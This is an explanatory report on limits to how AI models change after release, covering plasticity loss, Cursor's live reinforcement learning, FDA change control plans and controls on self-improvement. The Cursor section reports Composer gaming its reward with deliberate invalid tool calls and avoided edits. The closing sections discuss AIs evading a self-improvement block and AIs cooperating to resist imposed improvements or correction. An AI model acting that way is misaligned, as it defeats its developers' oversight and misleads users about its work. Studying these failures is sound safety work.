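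Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the sudden changes of language were not the only cause. One of the three, with 27 million parameters, did worse than at its first test only after 475 billion tokens of mixed text, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

The usual explanations, growing weights and inactive units, did not fit well. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles after the decline had begun. In the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. More than 95% of the units in one layer of that model eventually became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model declined more severely without a similar increase in inactive units. The group tuned the learning rates on new networks, and a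 higher rate might suit a long-trained network better, so an engineer might be able to reverse part of the measured decline by raising the rate.

The effects in the larger models were also small. The 314-million-parameter model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before it began to decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention stronger weight decay, which limits the size of a model's weights, as a possible remedy. They cite other work from 2026 in which it made models more adaptable but raised their loss during pretraining.

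*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Springer and colleagues, found a related problem in ordinary pretraining, which they call catastrophic overtraining. Models with 1 billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning when pretrained on more than about 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline at that point. Both results agree with the formula from the multilingual experiment, but two model sizes are a weak test of it.

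Overtrained models become more fragile, so changes to their parameters do more damage to what they have already learned. A tighter distance limit could reduce that damage, though as usual it would also restrict new learning. The theory in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* suggests that the decline may be unavoidable if the new task is very different from pretraining, even when fine-tuning penalizes change. According to the paper, the problem will probably get worse as developers build smaller models to save on running costs.

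## Systems that keep changing after release or improve themselves

Developers train and test most language models before release, then keep the weights fixed until the next version. As Transformer explains, telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights, and a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. This is the strictest possible update limit, since nothing that happens during use can change the weights.

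Tests before release are informative largely because the weights then stay fixed. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers. If the requests resemble those that users will send, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in 10,000. But this estimate applies only to the tested weights. Even a few further updates can make it obsolete, as the fine-tuning experiment with Llama-2 showed.

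A model with fixed weights repeats its mistakes until the next version, but letting every conversation change the weights would be risky. According to Transformer, malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist, and with enough updates even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, is a compromise in which the main model stays frozen while a small memory module updates its own weights during use whenever the input is surprising. The module still affects the output, so tests of the frozen part alone would not cover the whole system.

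### Coding models that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains some of its models on data from live use. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. According to Jain, most other providers released a new model every few months, but Cursor released new versions of Tab throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

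In Jain's simplified example of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, while showing one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The model does better to show a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated, but training with it produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

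Cursor releases versions so often because this kind of training needs data from the current policy. After each update, the company has to release the new model to users to find out how it behaves. Release is therefore a step in training, and people use each version before anyone knows how well it works in practice.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, a model that writes and edits code by using tools. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and releases the new version if a set of tests shows no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. In comparisons between groups of users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

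The model also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. This would have made edits much rarer, but Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

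Jackson and colleagues argue that a model will find it harder to get away with cheating in live training than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object. That is a good argument when users notice the fault, but code with a security hole may run perfectly and stay in the project for years, which would count in the model's favour.

Frequent releases also make it easier to miss a slow decline. At one version every five hours, a company could release about 34 a week. If each version solved 0.3 percentage points fewer test tasks than the one before, the model would be about 10 points worse after a week. Comparing neighbouring versions would hardly ever detect the change, because on a test with 1,000 tasks and a success rate of 60%, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline. Jackson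 and colleagues do not say whether Cursor does this, and they name no tests of safety behaviour.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally seek new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which can include retraining its AI model. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. The agency explained what it expects of these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the latest edition in August 2025. Makers must follow an authorised plan, although the guidance itself is not binding.

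A plan has three parts. In the first, the maker lists the intended changes, which should be few, specific and testable. Examples include retraining on more data of the same kind and accepting images from another make of scanner. The maker also states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether all devices will receive the same version.

The second part is a protocol for making each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the tests that the new version must pass and how users will learn of the update. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

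These requirements set what the device is for, what inputs it accepts and how well it must perform, but they do not limit how much its weights can change. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly clears). For subgroups of patients, its performance also could not fall below the previous version's by more than a set margin.

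The fixed targets stop overall performance from declining from one update to the next. Subgroups have weaker protection because their results are compared with those of the previous version. If each update could lower sensitivity by 3 percentage points in a subgroup that makes up 10% of patients, five updates could lower it by 15. Overall sensitivity would then fall by only 1.5 points and might still meet the target.

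The 2022 law does use a fixed reference when a new device is cleared by comparison with an older one. The maker must compare the new device with the older one as FDA authorised it, before any changes made under the older device's plan. Otherwise a series of small changes could gradually lower the standard for new products. The changed device can serve as the reference only after FDA reviews and clears a submission that includes those changes.

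### What the plan cannot cover

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. FDA also believes that most changes to the conditions or patients a device is meant for are too hard to assess in advance. If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the maker cannot release it under the plan, and rewriting the plan generally requires a new submission. A maker that departs from an authorised plan generally puts the device in breach of the law, and FDA can seek to have the device seized or ask for a court order against the maker.

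The FDA will consider plans that let software update its model without human review, even continuously. It suggests that device makers define "boundaries or guardrails" for the range of these updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. But it sets no standard boundary and decides each case based on the device's benefits and risks.

Updates that differ between hospitals are harder to test. If a hospital has 50 patients with a disease and its version detects 90% of them, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the hospital could hardly tell whether sensitivity had dropped to 85%. Pooling data from many hospitals would give a more precise figure, but it would be an average across the hospitals' different models.

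Few makers have used these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found them for only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Public documents mentioned all the recommended elements for 72% of the plans. The researchers conclude that makers face barriers not yet identified.

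Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, and Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found them for 30 of 295 devices cleared in 2025. The total of 58 for those two years is more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the studies must have identified plans or devices differently. All of them found plans for only a small minority of devices.

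The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first conformity assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they require no new assessment. Other changes require one if they affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The EU rule covers many more kinds of product than FDA's, but for many of them the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside reviewer has to approve the planned changes.

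Both approaches work best for a system with a narrow purpose. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), these devices can change through their prompts, the documents they retrieve or the underlying model, and are harder to confine to one intended use. A device may therefore behave differently even if its maker never retrains it. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper requests comments and, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), does not change policy.

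### Slowing down self-improvement

In these cases, people choose the reward, the tests and the permitted changes. An AI that improved itself would make some of those choices, and might find changes nobody had thought to list. One proposal, which Eliezer Yudkowsky called "controlled ascent", is to limit how fast such a system may improve. A pause would give people time to inspect the system before it improves too fast for them to keep up.

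Suppose people need four weeks to inspect a version. The first version takes 12 weeks to build its successor, and each later version works twice as fast as the one before. New versions then appear after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 weeks. Inspectors keep up at first, but they finish inspecting the second new version in week 22, a week after the third appears. With a minimum of four weeks between versions, the third would appear in week 22 and the fourth in week 26, so people could finish inspecting each version by the time the next one appeared.

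The limit has no effect until improvement speeds up, so it has little downside in the early stages. Later it also delays useful improvements, including repairs to faults that the inspectors find. The extra time is valuable only if the inspectors know what to look for and can stop the process when they find it.

A limit on how much each version may change does not limit the total change, just as many small updates can move a model's weights a long way. If every version may be 5% more capable than the last, 12 monthly versions make the system 1.8 times as capable. With daily versions, the factor after a year would be about 50 million. A distance limit would cap the total change between inspections, for example by requiring that no version be more than twice as capable as the last one that people fully inspected. The system could then go through 14 improvements of 5% before it had to wait for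 another full inspection.

Both limits require measuring capability on a single scale, but no agreed unit exists. Suppose an AI agent completes each step of a task correctly 95% of the time, and an improved version does so 99% of the time. The improved version is about 4% better per step. On a task of 100 steps that allows no errors, its success rate is 37% rather than 0.6%, about 60 times higher. A 5% limit on improvement would allow the change under the first measure but not the second.

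Other possible units also have problems. The distance between old and new weights is a poor guide to behaviour, and a system can become more capable without any change to its weights if it gets better tools or instructions. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it would miss improvements from more efficient methods. The FDA can avoid most of this difficulty because a diagnostic device, unlike a general-purpose system, has a defined job and a short list of error rates that matter to patients.

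### Whether an AI would accept the limit

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, thought AI might very quickly go far beyond the human level. He argued that safety must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such methods might work for a while but would fail in the long run. He also called it "conservative" to assume that people cannot constrain an AI by force. By that standard, a limit on how fast or how far an AI changes is not enough if it works only against the AI's will.

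Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* agrees that the first highly capable AI systems should probably not improve themselves as fast as possible, but objects to relying only on a block to prevent it. Greater capability helps with almost any goal. Suppose an AI has the goal of proving theorems and could prove 100 as it is or 1,000 after improving itself. With self-improvement blocked, it would prove 900 fewer theorems, so it has a reason to search for a way around the block. If the block is the only safety measure, safety depends on the AI not finding a way around it.

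Arbital therefore calls for a design in which the AI has no incentive to improve itself, but does not explain how to build one. The objection also assumes a system that plans towards a goal and understands how the limit affects that goal. It does not apply to a flight controller with bounded gains, which cannot plan to remove its bounds.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that such an AI may have a stronger reason to stay as it is. People worry about creating a more capable AI because they cannot be sure it will share their goals, and an AI considering a more capable successor faces the same problem. His argument assumes only that the AI acts as if it had goals, so readers can take talk of what it wants or fears as metaphor.

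An AI that copies its goal into a more capable successor may still come into conflict with it. Suppose an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. A successor with an exact copy of that rule gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the original AI has to compete for steel with a more capable system. The AI could instead give both systems one shared objective, or modify its own code. Salib argues that these methods also carry risks, because a more capable system may develop new subgoals that work against the original goal.

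The outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and ensuring that a successor shares its goals. If it can improve itself before it recognises the danger, it may go ahead. If it recognises the danger but cannot yet control a successor's goals, it should hold back. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely, because a system of roughly human ability could understand the risk while controlling a successor's goals remained hard. He predicts that progress would then level off for a time, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems.

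An AI may choose to improve itself even when it doubts that its successor will share its goals. In the theorem example, suppose a successor with different goals would prove no theorems. Self-improvement still gives a better expected result if the chance of keeping the goal is above 10%, because 10% of 1,000 is 100, the number the AI would prove without improving. At a 50% chance, the AI would expect 500 theorems from improving now. Waiting would be better only if it could raise that chance enough to make up for the delay.

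Salib's argument also concerns what an AI would choose for itself, but developers can order improvements that it would not have chosen, and a system without lasting goals of its own might make them. He argues that AI systems could cooperate to resist such improvements, perhaps more easily than people can. Such resistance would slow self-improvement without giving people control over it. Retraining by people could also change an AI's goals, so an AI that avoided self-improvement for Salib's reason would have the same reason to resist correction.
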